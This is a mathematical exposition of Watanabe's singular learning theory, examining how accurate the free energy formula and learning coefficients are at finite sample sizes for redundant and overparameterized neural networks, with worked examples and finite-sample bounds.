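# Finite-sample validity of Watanabe's free energy formula for overparameterized neural networks

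## What does Watanabe's free energy formula say, and what does it assume?

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed since the late 1990s, is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings make exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the standard example, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections does not change the function the network computes. Classical large-sample statistics excludes such models by assumption, but Watanabe's free energy formula covers them. The formula measures a model's complexity by a geometric quantity, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters used in the classical theory.

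Deep learning researchers became interested in the formula because large networks often predict well on new data even though their parameter counts suggest they should not. A measure of complexity smaller than the parameter count might explain why. But the formula describes a limit in which the network stays fixed while the number of training samples goes to infinity. Many networks in use have at least as many parameters as training samples, and for these it is not obvious that the limit is a good guide to behavior at the actual sample size.

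### The Bayesian set-up

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x \mid w)$, one for each setting $w$ of its $d$ parameters. A neural network that predicts a number fits this description once one adds noise: given an input, the model's distribution for the output is a bell curve centred on whatever the network computes. Alongside the model, a Bayesian statistician picks a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability distribution over parameters that expresses how plausible each one is before any data arrive. Then come $n$ samples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ from some unknown distribution $q(x)$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each parameter by the probability which that parameter gave to the samples, and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

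$$p(w \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) = \frac{1}{Z_n}\,\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid w), \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid w)\,dw .$$

The reweighted distribution is the posterior. The constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data, and the free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$. A low free energy means that the model and prior predicted the data well, so statisticians compare free energies to choose between models.

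The formula involves two losses. The training loss $L_n(w) = -\frac1n\sum_i \log p(X_i \mid w)$ is an average over the samples. The population loss $L(w)$ is the expected value of the same quantity over $q$, so it cannot be computed from the data alone. Let $w_0$ be a parameter that minimizes the population loss, and let $K(w) = L(w) - L(w_0)$ be the excess loss of $w$. For a network with unit-variance Gaussian noise that can represent the true function, $K(w)$ is half the mean squared difference between the network's function and the true one.

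### Measuring complexity by volume

$V(\varepsilon)$ is the prior probability of the set of parameters with $K(w) \le \varepsilon$, which are nearly as good as the best. This volume shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and the theory depends on how fast it shrinks.

A first example is the bowl $K(w) = w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The set where $K \le \varepsilon$ is a ball of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so its volume is a constant times $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, and each extra parameter makes that volume shrink faster as $\varepsilon \to 0$.

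Now take two parameters and $K(a,b) = a^2b^2$. Up to a constant factor, this is the excess loss of a tiny network that computes $f(x) = abx$ when the true function is zero. The network is right whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, so the best parameters form a cross, and the near-best ones form a band around it that widens towards the crossing. With a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$, a short integration gives

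$$V(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bigl(1 + \tfrac12\log(1/\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The exponent is 1/2, compared with 1 for the two-dimensional bowl, and a logarithm also appears. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, the band holds about 5.6% of the prior, roughly 700 times as much as the bowl does.

In general, for models that meet the conditions below,

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1} \qquad (\varepsilon \to 0).$$

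The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in algebraic geometry. The integer $m$, between 1 and $d$, is the multiplicity. The bowl has $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, and the cross has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$.

A model is regular if it has a single best parameter and the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ there is positive definite, so that the loss rises quadratically in every direction. When the model can represent $q$ exactly, this matrix is the Fisher information. Near its optimum, every regular model looks like the bowl, up to a stretch of the axes, so $\lambda = d/2$ if the prior is positive there. All other models are singular. If the prior is positive on the best parameters, $\lambda$ never exceeds $d/2$ and can be read as half an effective number of parameters. When the best parameters form a smooth surface and the loss rises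 quadratically away from it, $\lambda$ is exactly half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

At crossings and other singular points the geometry takes more work. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a neural network with three parameters and $K(a,b,c) = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$. Here the minimum is again a pair of crossing lines, $c = 0$ with $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, but the loss is much flatter in some directions away from them than in others. The tool for such cases is a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka, the resolution of singularities. It supplies a change of variables $w = g(u)$ after which, in each of finitely many patches, $K$ is a plain product of even powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, and the prior times the volume distortion of the map is a product $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$ times a positive function. Then

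$$\lambda = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2k_j},$$

with the minimum taken over all patches as well, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach it. For the cross no change of variables is needed: both coordinates have $k = 1$ and $h = 0$, hence 1/2 twice over. For the three-parameter network the calculation gives $\lambda = 3/4$ and $m = 1$. Counting parameters would have given 3/2.

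$\lambda$ depends on the unknown distribution $q$ as well as on the network, since $q$ determines where the best parameters lie. If the true function for the tiny network is $f(x) = x$ instead of zero, the best parameters form the smooth curve $ab = 1$, which has no crossing, and $m$ drops from 2 to 1. Different parts of the optimal set can also have different local exponents, and $\lambda$ is the smallest of these, the exponent of the most degenerate part.

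### The formula

Watanabe proved that, as $n$ goes to infinity,

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + R_n, \qquad R_n = \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The first term is the best parameter's loss on the samples, which grows in proportion to $n$. The second is the additional loss from not knowing that parameter in advance. The $O_p(1)$ term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows, but its size at realistic $n$ is a separate question.

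For a regular model $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$, so the $\log\log n$ term vanishes and the penalty is $\frac d2\log n$. This is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978 and statisticians still routinely use to choose between models. BIC usually replaces the unobservable $L_n(w_0)$ with the training loss at the best-fitting parameter $\hat w$. This substitution is harmless at this order in regular models, but Watanabe warns against it in singular ones. There the gap $nL_n(w_0) - nL_n(\hat w)$ is still of constant order in $n$, but it is much larger than the $d/2$ it averages in a regular model. A network with spare units can use them to fit noise, so its training loss at $\hat w$ makes it look better than it is.

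For the three-parameter network and 1,000 samples, the penalty $\lambda\log n$ is about 5.2, compared with 10.4 under BIC. If we ignore the remainder terms, BIC would understate the marginal likelihood of that network by a factor of nearly 180.

A companion result concerns prediction. The Bayesian forecast for a new sample averages $p(x \mid w)$ over the posterior. Let $G_n$ be the population loss of that averaged forecast, or the Bayesian test loss. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives its expected value as

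$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = L(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{n} + o\!\left(\frac1n\right).$$

The free energy is the accumulated loss from predicting the samples one after another, so for every $n$, the expected test loss after $n$ samples exactly equals the expected free energy at $n+1$ minus the expected free energy at $n$. The $\lambda/n$ term appears because the difference between $\lambda\log(n+1)$ and $\lambda\log n$ is close to $\lambda/n$. This alone doesn't prove the result, because a bounded remainder can still fluctuate from one $n$ to the next, but Watanabe derives it separately. The expected training loss of the same forecast depends on both $\lambda$ and a second quantity, the singular fluctuation.

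All of this describes the posterior, but practitioners train networks by gradient descent. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that it is an open question whether gradient descent ends up where the posterior concentrates.

### Why volume turns into a logarithm

The proof idea fits in a few lines, and it also shows where a finite sample could cause trouble.

Start by pulling the loss of the best parameter out of the marginal likelihood:

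$$Z_n = e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\int e^{-nK_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw, \qquad K_n(w) = L_n(w) - L_n(w_0).$$

If the sample were perfectly representative, $K_n$ would equal $K$, and the integral would weight the prior by $e^{-nK(w)}$. This factor is close to 1 where $K(w)$ is well below $1/n$ and close to 0 where it is well above, so the integral is roughly the prior volume of the region $K \le 1/n$, which is $V(1/n) \approx c\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. The negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. A more careful calculation, which sorts the parameters by their value of $K$ and integrates, changes only the constant, which becomes $-\log\bigl(c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\bigr)$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function.

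The sample is not perfectly representative, of course. One can write

$$nK_n(w) = nK(w) - \sqrt{nK(w)}\;\xi_n(w),$$

where $\xi_n(w)$ is the sampling noise, scaled so that it has a typical size independent of $n$. In the region that counts, $nK$ is of order one, so the noise term is of order one as well. It multiplies the integral by some random factor that neither grows nor vanishes with $n$, and after the logarithm this factor disappears into the $O_p(1)$. Most of the difficulty lies in making $\xi_n$ respectable. Its definition divides by $\sqrt{K(w)}$, which is zero at every best parameter, and near a crossing the resulting 0/0 has no unique limit. After Hironaka's change of variables the zeros in numerator and denominator cancel, and $\xi_n$ converges to a well-behaved Gaussian random function. Watanabe's main contribution was to see that one device from algebraic geometry settles the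 volume and the noise together.

The volume law holds as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and the formula evaluates it at a loss scale near $\varepsilon = 1/n$, or more exactly $\lambda/n$, which is the posterior average of $K$ in the noiseless calculation. The formula is a good approximation once $\lambda/n$ is small enough for the power law to be accurate, but the theorem does not specify how small that is.

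### What the theorem requires

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, state the full hypotheses for models with finitely many outcomes. The samples must be independent draws from one distribution $q$, because the noise term depends on the convergence of $\xi_n$ to a Gaussian limit, which is a version of the central limit theorem.

The log-likelihood ratio $\log\bigl(p(x \mid w_0)/p(x \mid w)\bigr)$ must be an analytic function of $w$, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Without this requirement, the exponent may not exist. For example, $K(w) = e^{-1/w^2}$ is smooth but not analytic at zero, and its volume of near-best parameters shrinks like $1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, slower than any power of $\varepsilon$. Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh meet the requirement, but networks with the popular rectified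 linear unit, $\max(x,0)$, do not, because their loss is only piecewise analytic. In his lecture slides *Singular learning theory*, Pepin Lehalleur (2024) says that a theory for that case looks possible but technically daunting. He adds that in practice people pretend everything is close enough to analytic, and that this seems to work.

The parameter set must be compact (closed and bounded), with a boundary defined by analytic inequalities. Compactness keeps the number of patches finite, so the minimum defining $\lambda$ exists, and it excludes contributions from parameters that go to infinity. The prior must be smooth, and its zeros can change $\lambda$. For example, Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in regular statistics, is zero at singular points, which makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$.

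The least familiar condition, relatively finite variance, requires a constant $c_0$ such that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio never exceeds $c_0K(w)$. So as a parameter's average loss approaches the optimum, the differences between its log-likelihood and that of $w_0$ on individual samples must also shrink to zero; otherwise $\xi_n$ would diverge near the optimum. The condition holds whenever the model is regular or some parameter reproduces $q$ exactly. A singular model that cannot represent $q$ may violate it, and Watanabe notes that the free energy then behaves differently. The condition also implies that all optimal parameters define the same distribution. A network violates this if it can get either half of its task right but is too small to get both, and does equally well either way. Hardly anyone believes that a real network contains the exact process behind its data, so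 in most applications the condition is an assumption, though a plausible one.

The most important assumption for large networks, which is only implicit in the notation, is that the model, the prior, the distribution $q$ and therefore $d$ are all fixed before $n$ starts to grow. For each such choice, the formula is accurate to a given tolerance beyond some sample size, which may differ from one network to the next. If the network grows along with the data, there is no guarantee that $n$ ever reaches the required size. For example, if $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $n$, the loss scale $\lambda/n$ from the proof does not shrink, and the posterior never reaches the region of small $\varepsilon$ where the volume law applies. The remainder is also bounded in $n$ only for a fixed network, with no claim that one bound holds for a whole sequence of networks.

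Watanabe's formula describes the limit in which the sample size $n$ grows while the model stays fixed, and researchers who compute learning coefficients sometimes note that this limit does not match their application. In *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026) study a model from educational testing in which $N$ people answer $M$ questions. Each question has two parameters, for its difficulty and for how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, and each person has one, for ability. Fixing the zero point of the ability scale leaves $d = 2M + N - 1$ parameters. They derive $\lambda$ and $m$ explicitly for every true distribution that the model can represent, but they keep $M$ and $N$ fixed and treat an entire table of answers as one sample, as if the same people took the same test $n$ times without learning anything. In real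 testing, more data means more people, and each new person adds a parameter. With 20 questions, 1,000 people give 20,000 answers and 1,039 parameters, and doubling the number of people doubles the answers and nearly doubles the parameters. Suzuki and colleagues state that their results do not directly provide learning coefficients for this case. $\lambda$ still exists for each $N$, but Watanabe's theorem relates it to the free energy only as $n$ grows with $N$ fixed.

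*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the $O_p(1)$ term as inherently asymptotic, with no explicit control at any given $n$, and sets out to develop a non-asymptotic version of the theory. Pepin Lehalleur thinks the original proofs do yield bounds for every $n$, though he knew of nobody who had used them.

### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

Statisticians and deep learning researchers tend to mean different things by "overparameterized". In Watanabe's writing, a network is overparameterized if it has more units or layers than it needs to represent the process that generated the data, regardless of the number of samples. "Redundant" is a clearer name for such a network. Redundancy creates crossings and flat directions, so it is the usual reason for $\lambda$ to fall below $d/2$.

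In deep learning, "overparameterized" more often means that the network has more parameters than training samples ($d > n$), and such a network can usually fit every sample exactly. Levine cites Zhang and colleagues' result that a two-layer network with $2n + D$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ points in $D$ dimensions. For example, 2,010 parameters are enough to memorise a thousand random labels on ten-dimensional inputs.

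Watanabe's theorem fully handles redundancy at a fixed $d$, but it does not address $d > n$. Either condition can occur without the other. The tiny network $f(x) = abx$ with true function zero is redundant, but with a million samples it has far more samples than parameters, and the formula suits it well. Linear regression with 200 unrelated inputs, each with a real effect, is a regular model with no redundancy and $\lambda = 100$. With only 100 samples, the approximation $\lambda/n$ gives an excess test loss of 1 for any prior. But 100 samples determine at most 100 of the 200 directions in parameter space. A Gaussian prior stays unchanged in the posterior along the remaining directions, so the true excess loss depends heavily on the prior.

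Large networks are typically overparameterized in both senses, but conclusions about one do not automatically apply to the other. Pepin Lehalleur points out that extra parameters always raise the test loss in regular models but need not in singular ones, and that this matters because overparameterized networks generalize well in practice. This contrast is correct, and it explains how redundant parameters can add little to the test loss when $n$ is large. However, most of the networks that generalize well in practice also have $d > n$, and for them the theorem gives $\lambda$ without guaranteeing that $\lambda/n$ is close to the excess loss.

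## How large are the terms that the leading approximation drops?

Watanabe's formula is asymptotic, but the free energy also satisfies two relations that hold for every sample size and every number of parameters, including $d > n$.

### What holds at every n and d

The first relation is the identity between test loss and free energy, and its proof is short. The probability that the Bayesian forecast gives to a new sample $x$ is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods,

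$$p(x \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) = \int p(x \mid w)\,p(w \mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\,dw = \frac{Z_{n+1}}{Z_n},$$

where $Z_{n+1}$ counts $x$ as sample number $n+1$. Minus the logarithm of the left side is the forecast's loss on $x$, and minus the logarithm of the right side is $F_{n+1} - F_n$. Averaging over all the samples gives $\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n]$. Summed up from $F_0 = 0$, this makes $\mathbb{E}[F_n]$ a total of $n$ expected test losses. None of them can be smaller than the entropy $S$ of the data-generating distribution, which is the loss of a forecaster who knows $q$. So $\mathbb{E}[F_n]$ is at least $nS$.

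The second relation is an upper bound. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, show that if some parameter reproduces $q$ exactly, then for every positive $n$

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \le nS - \log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The proof rests on Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Take any probability density $\rho(w)$ that does not depend on the data. Then

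$$-\log\int e^{-nK_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \;\le\; \int nK_n(w)\,\rho(w)\,dw + \int \rho(w)\log\frac{\rho(w)}{\varphi(w)}\,dw .$$

The average of $K_n(w)$ over data sets is $K(w)$, so taking expectations replaces $K_n$ with $K$ on the right side. Setting $\rho$ proportional to $e^{-nK}\varphi$ then makes the right side exactly $-\log\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$. Adding back $nL_n(w_0)$, whose expectation is $nS$, finishes the argument. If no parameter reproduces $q$, the same steps work with $L(w_0)$ in place of $S$.

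The integral is at least $e^{-n\varepsilon}V(\varepsilon)$ for any $\varepsilon$, because the parameters with $K \le \varepsilon$ alone contribute that much. So

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] - nS \;\le\; n\varepsilon - \log V(\varepsilon) \qquad \text{for every } \varepsilon > 0 .$$

This version uses the actual prior volume at a finite loss scale, whether or not the power law holds at that scale. A network of any size therefore has a small expected free energy if a reasonable share of its prior lies close to the truth. Dividing this free energy by $n$ bounds the excess test loss averaged over all smaller sample sizes, but not the excess at a particular $n$, since the test loss need not fall with each added sample.

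The tightness of the bound depends on the ratio of parameters to data. In the earlier example of linear regression with 200 inputs and 100 samples, suppose that the inputs are independent with unit variance, the noise has unit variance, the prior on the weights is standard Gaussian, and the squares of the true weights sum to 1. The bound on $\mathbb{E}[F_n] - nS$ is then 462, while a direct calculation gives about 201. The bound includes contributions from directions that the samples cannot determine, as does the leading term $\frac d2\log n$, which is 461.

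### What the remainder contains

Subtract $nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ from the free energy, and what remains is the $O_p(1)$ term. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, write it out on the way to another result. Up to a part that vanishes with $n$, it equals

$$-\log\int du^*\int_0^\infty t^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-t+\sqrt t\,\xi_n(u)}\,dt .$$

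Here $t$ stands for $nK$, the excess loss in units of $1/n$, and $u$ runs over the most degenerate of the best parameters. The measure $du^*$ includes the prior density at those parameters and the volume distortion of Hironaka's map. Without the sampling noise $\xi_n$, the expression would be a constant set by the prior and the geometry. The noise adds a random part that does not vanish as $n$ grows.

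Some authors nevertheless write the last term as $o_p(1)$, which would mean that it disappears as $n$ grows. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) does this, for example. A regular model is enough to rule it out. Near the best parameter, write $w = w_0 + v$, and let $I$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, here the Fisher information. Then

$$nK_n(w) \approx \tfrac n2\,v^{\mathsf T} I v - \sqrt n\;v^{\mathsf T} I^{1/2} g ,$$

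where $g$ is a vector of $d$ random numbers that are approximately independent standard Gaussians. Completing the square and integrating over $v$ gives

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w_0) + \frac d2\log n + \Bigl[\log\frac1{\varphi(w_0)} - \frac d2\log 2\pi + \frac12\log\det I\Bigr] - \frac12\|g\|^2 .$$

The last term has mean $-d/2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{d/2}$ at every large $n$, so it does not converge to zero or any other constant. With a thousand parameters, its mean is $-500$ and its standard deviation is about 22.

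The terms in the brackets also add up over parameters. Troiani and Murfet quote a bound for regular models that contains these constants except the $-d/2$, which is missing because the bound is one-sided. If the prior is uniform over an interval of width $A$ for each parameter, then $\log(1/\varphi(w_0))$ is $d\log A$, so an interval ten times wider adds 2.3 per parameter. The leading term adds $\frac12\log n$ per parameter, which is 5.5 at $n = 60{,}000$. The bracketed terms are constant in $n$, but in regular models they grow with the number of parameters, as does the leading term, compared with which they are supposed to be negligible.

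In a singular model, $\lambda$ may stay small while the remainder still depends on every parameter. The random part of the remainder is at most about half the squared maximum of $\xi_n$ over the most degenerate parameters, and this maximum tends to be larger when the set of such parameters is richer.

Estimating the free energy by sampling adds a further error. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) gives the order of this error as $\sqrt{\log n}$ for singular models under WBIC, Watanabe's sampling-based approximation.

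### Two parameters, worked through

For $K(a,b) = a^2b^2$ one can compute every term. Take a uniform prior on the square $[-1,1]^2$; by symmetry the unit square $[0,1]^2$ gives the same integral. The integrand depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the size of their product, $t = |ab|$, and $t$ has density $-\log t$ on the interval from 0 to 1. So two dimensions reduce to one:

$$Z(n) = \int_0^1 e^{-nt^2}(-\log t)\,dt = \frac1{\sqrt n}\int_0^{\sqrt n} e^{-s^2}\bigl(\tfrac12\log n - \log s\bigr)\,ds ,$$

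with $s = \sqrt n\,t$. For any sizeable $n$ the upper limit might as well be infinity. Then both integrals have closed forms, and

$$-\log Z(n) \approx \tfrac12\log n - \log\bigl[0.443\,(\log n + 1.96)\bigr].$$

The constant 0.443 is $\sqrt\pi/4$, and 1.96 is Euler's constant plus $2\log 2$. Differentiating with respect to $\log n$ gives the slope $\frac12 - 1/(\log n + 1.96)$. This slope acts as an effective coefficient $\lambda(n)$ and tends to $\lambda = \frac12$ as $n$ grows. The figures below are calculated from these two expressions.

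| $n$ | $\lambda\log n$ | $\lambda\log n - \log\log n$ | $-\log Z(n)$ | slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.30 | 0.78 | 1.23 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 1.52 | 2.08 | 0.39 |
| 60,000 | 5.50 | 3.10 | 3.75 | 0.42 |
| $10^6$ | 6.91 | 4.28 | 4.96 | 0.44 |
| $10^{12}$ | 13.82 | 10.50 | 11.24 | 0.47 |

At 60,000 samples, the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits, $\lambda\log n$ alone is 47% too large, and at a trillion samples it is still 23% too large. Including the $\log\log n$ term makes the estimate 0.65 too small at 60,000 samples, and adding the constant $-\log 0.443 = 0.81$ then makes it 0.16 too large. This error shrinks only like $1.96/\log n$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of samples. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) calls the convergence of a toy model with multiplicity 2 "logarithmically slow"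 and adds that it depends explicitly on the width of the Gaussian prior around the parameter under study.

The prior's width also affects the size of the dropped terms. Lin's *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* shows that a similar integral, that of $e^{-nxy}$ over a square of side $M$, equals $\frac1n(\log n + 2\log M + 0.577)$ plus an exponentially small error, so the width contributes a term that adds to $\log n$. In the $a^2b^2$ example, making the prior ten times wider in both $a$ and $b$ has the same effect as multiplying $n$ by 10,000. At 60,000 samples this raises $-\log Z$ from 3.75 to 7.82, while $\lambda\log n$ stays at 5.50, so the leading term is too large for the original prior and too small for the wider one.

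These figures leave out sampling noise. The network $f(x) = abx$ has exactly $K = a^2b^2$ if the inputs have mean square 2, the noise has unit variance and the true function is zero. In any particular sample, the noise correlates slightly with the inputs. If $g$ is that correlation, scaled to be a standard Gaussian, then $nK_n \approx na^2b^2 - \sqrt{2n}\,g\,ab$. In the limit this multiplies the integral by $e^{g^2/2}$ and lowers the free energy by $g^2/2$, which averages ½ with a standard deviation of 0.7. At 60,000 samples the expected value of $F_n - nS$ is about 3.3. The Jensen bound gives 3.75, which is off by less than half a unit and much closer than $\lambda\log n$.

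### Bounds that hold at finite n

Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, treat the same kind of integral with elementary probability instead of complex analysis. They assume that Hironaka's change of variables has already been applied, so that $K$ is a single product $w_1^{2k_1}\cdots w_d^{2k_d}$ on the unit cube and the prior is proportional to $w_1^{h_1}\cdots w_d^{h_d}$. Under this prior, the variables $-\log w_j^{2k_j}$ are independent and exponential with rates $\lambda_j = (h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $-\log K$ is their sum. The smallest rate is $\lambda$, and $m$ coordinates share it. From this they show that $\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw$ lies between two multiples of $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$, with constants that do not depend on $n$.

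The theorem only asserts that the constants exist, but the proof shows what sets them. When all the rates differ, the integral is, up to negligible terms, a sum of powers $n^{-\lambda_j}$, and the coefficient of each contains the factors $\lambda_r/(\lambda_r - \lambda_j)$ for all the other coordinates $r$. These blow up when two rates nearly coincide. Suppose there are two coordinates with rates 0.5 and 0.6. Then

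$$\int e^{-nK}\varphi\,dw \approx 5.32\,n^{-0.5} - 4.47\,n^{-0.6} .$$

The second term still cancels 28% of the first at $n = 60{,}000$, and this share falls to 1% only at about $n = 10^{19}$. This example has no $\log\log n$ term because $m = 1$.

When all the rates are equal, the constant depends strongly on how many there are. Consider a chain of $d$ scalar weights, $f(x) = w_1w_2\cdots w_d\,x$, with true function zero, the same inputs as before and a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$ for each weight. Then $K = w_1^2\cdots w_d^2$. At any depth $\lambda = \frac12$, and $m = d$. The constant in $-\log Z$ works out as $\log\bigl(2^d(d-1)!/\sqrt\pi\bigr)$, which is 0.81 for two weights and 19.2 for ten. For ten weights and 60,000 samples, the terms are

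- $\lambda\log n = 5.50$,
- $-(m-1)\log\log n = -21.58$,
- the constant, 19.16.

They add up to 3.08, whereas the integral gives 0.08. Without the constant, the first two terms would make the integral larger than 1, which is impossible for a prior average of $e^{-nK}$.

The true value is so small because most networks drawn from the prior already compute a function indistinguishable from zero at this sample size, which leaves almost nothing to learn from the data. The average of $-\log w^2$ for one weight is 2, so the product of ten squared weights is typically around $e^{-20}$, while $1/n$ is about $e^{-11}$. The volume law for small $\varepsilon$ is correct, but it applies only at loss scales much smaller than 60,000 samples can resolve. The formula fails here because the network is much simpler than its learning coefficient suggests.

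Bhattacharya and colleagues also give an exact expansion of the real, noisy integral when the relevant rates are all equal. It is $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$ times a random integral, plus a remainder of order $1/\log n$ relative to the leading term. The 1.96 in the two-parameter example is such a remainder. But a general network requires several changes of variables, one for each patch of the parameter space. The results don't give the number of patches or how the maps distort the prior, and neither is known for a large network.

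*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* avoids the patches in its first step. Wang and Yang, who wrote it, bound the posterior average of the excess population loss by a multiple of

$$\frac1n\Bigl[-\log\int e^{-c\,nR(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw + \log\frac2\delta\Bigr]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the excess loss and $c$ is an explicit number. The inequality holds for any $n$ and $d$, since it takes the integral as it is. Its price is a weaker posterior than the Bayesian one. With squared loss, unit noise and predictions between $-1$ and 1, their conditions require an inverse temperature below 1/9, where ordinary Bayesian inference uses 1.

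Their second step replaces the integral by $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant that depends on the dimension. They work out this constant for matrix completion, which recovers a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix of rank $r$ from some noisy entries, using a product of two factors with inner dimension $H$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with $r = 2$ and $H = 10$, their formula gives $\lambda = 5{,}982$, compared with 10,000 from counting parameters. With 100,000 observed entries, $\lambda\log n$ is about 69,000. Their constant is of order $H^2(d_1+d_2)$ times a logarithm, and $H^2(d_1+d_2)$ alone is 200,000. This is only an upper bound, so the true constant may be far smaller. But the bound guarantees little for this matrix unless $\log n$ is much larger, and there are only a million entries to observe.

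### When several distributions are equally good

The remainder has stayed bounded in $n$ so far, but it can grow if the network cannot represent $q$ and several different distributions within it tie for best. Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance excludes this case. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) show that the expected free energy then gains a term $-\mu\sqrt n$, with $\mu \ge 0$, which outgrows the logarithm when $\mu > 0$. The two logarithmic terms remain, but $\lambda$ and $m$ are replaced by averages over the tied optima, weighted by how often each optimum fits the sample best. The new term arises because tied optima have the same population loss, but their training losses on a given sample differ by amounts of order $1/\sqrt n$. Multiplied by $n$, these differences become of order $\sqrt n$, and the lowest training loss determines this part of the free energy. For two optima,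 $\mu = \sqrt{v/2\pi}$, where $v$ is the variance, over a single observation, of the difference between their log-likelihoods.

Their example fits a single sigmoid unit to a trapezoid-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. The unit can follow the rise or the fall but not both, and by symmetry the two solutions are equally good. Near each solution the model is regular with two parameters, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. They averaged the free energy over at least 10,000 simulated data sets at each $n$ from 100 to 600. The average followed the predicted curve, up to an offset that stayed of the same order throughout. By numerical integration $\mu$ is roughly 1.8, so at $n = 600$ the new term is about $-43$, while $\lambda\log n$ is 6.4.

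The $\sqrt n$ term disappears if we measure the free energy from the optimum that fits the sample best instead of from a fixed $w_0$. A related effect remains in the expected test loss, which is $L(w_0) - \mu/(2\sqrt n)$ to leading order, below that of any single parameter. This gain has to come from samples that the two optima fit almost equally well, which occur with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. The predictive distribution is then a genuine mixture of the two optima's distributions, and a mixture can predict better than either one. Nagayasu and Watanabe instead attribute the gain to the posterior concentrating on the optimum that fits the sample best, but both optima have test loss $L(w_0)$, so choosing between them cannot help on new data.

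The logarithmic form can also fail without ties. Nagayasu and Watanabe cite an earlier example of Watanabe's in which the best distribution is unique but the variance condition fails. In that example, the extra term is of order $n^{1/3}$ in the free energy and $n^{-2/3}$ in the test loss.

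## Does the learning coefficient stay small as the network grows?

Suppose a small network generated the data, and a statistician who does not know its size fits a much larger one. If $\lambda$ depended only on the small network, the statistician could choose any larger size without increasing the leading complexity term of the free energy, $\lambda \log n$. Mathematicians have proved something close to this for several kinds of network, although the details depend on the activation function, and the constant term behaves differently from $\lambda$.

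### Deep ReLU networks

The most general result for deep nonlinear networks comes from Nagayasu and Watanabe, who apply the Jensen bound on $\mathbb{E}[F_n]$ to networks of rectified linear units. Their generating network has $N^*$ layers, counting the input as the first, with widths $H_1^*,\dots,H_{N^*}^*$, and unit-variance Gaussian noise on its output. The model has $N \ge N^*$ layers with widths $H_1,\dots,H_N$, and the same inputs and outputs. Each of its hidden layers is at least as wide as the matching layer of the generating network, and any additional layers are at least as wide as the generating network's last hidden layer. Then

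$$\mathbb{E}[F_n] \le nS + \lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}}\log n + C .$$

If the inputs are bounded, or never negative, the coefficient is

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = \frac12\sum_{k=2}^{N^*}H_k^*\,(H_{k-1}^*+1),$$

which is half the number of weights and biases in the generating network. For other inputs it is larger by $\frac12H_3^*(H_2-H_2^*)$. (The paper attaches the phrase "half the number of parameters" to the larger formula, but it fits only the smaller one.) The number of layers in the model appears in neither formula. The width of its first hidden layer, $H_2$, does appear in the general one.

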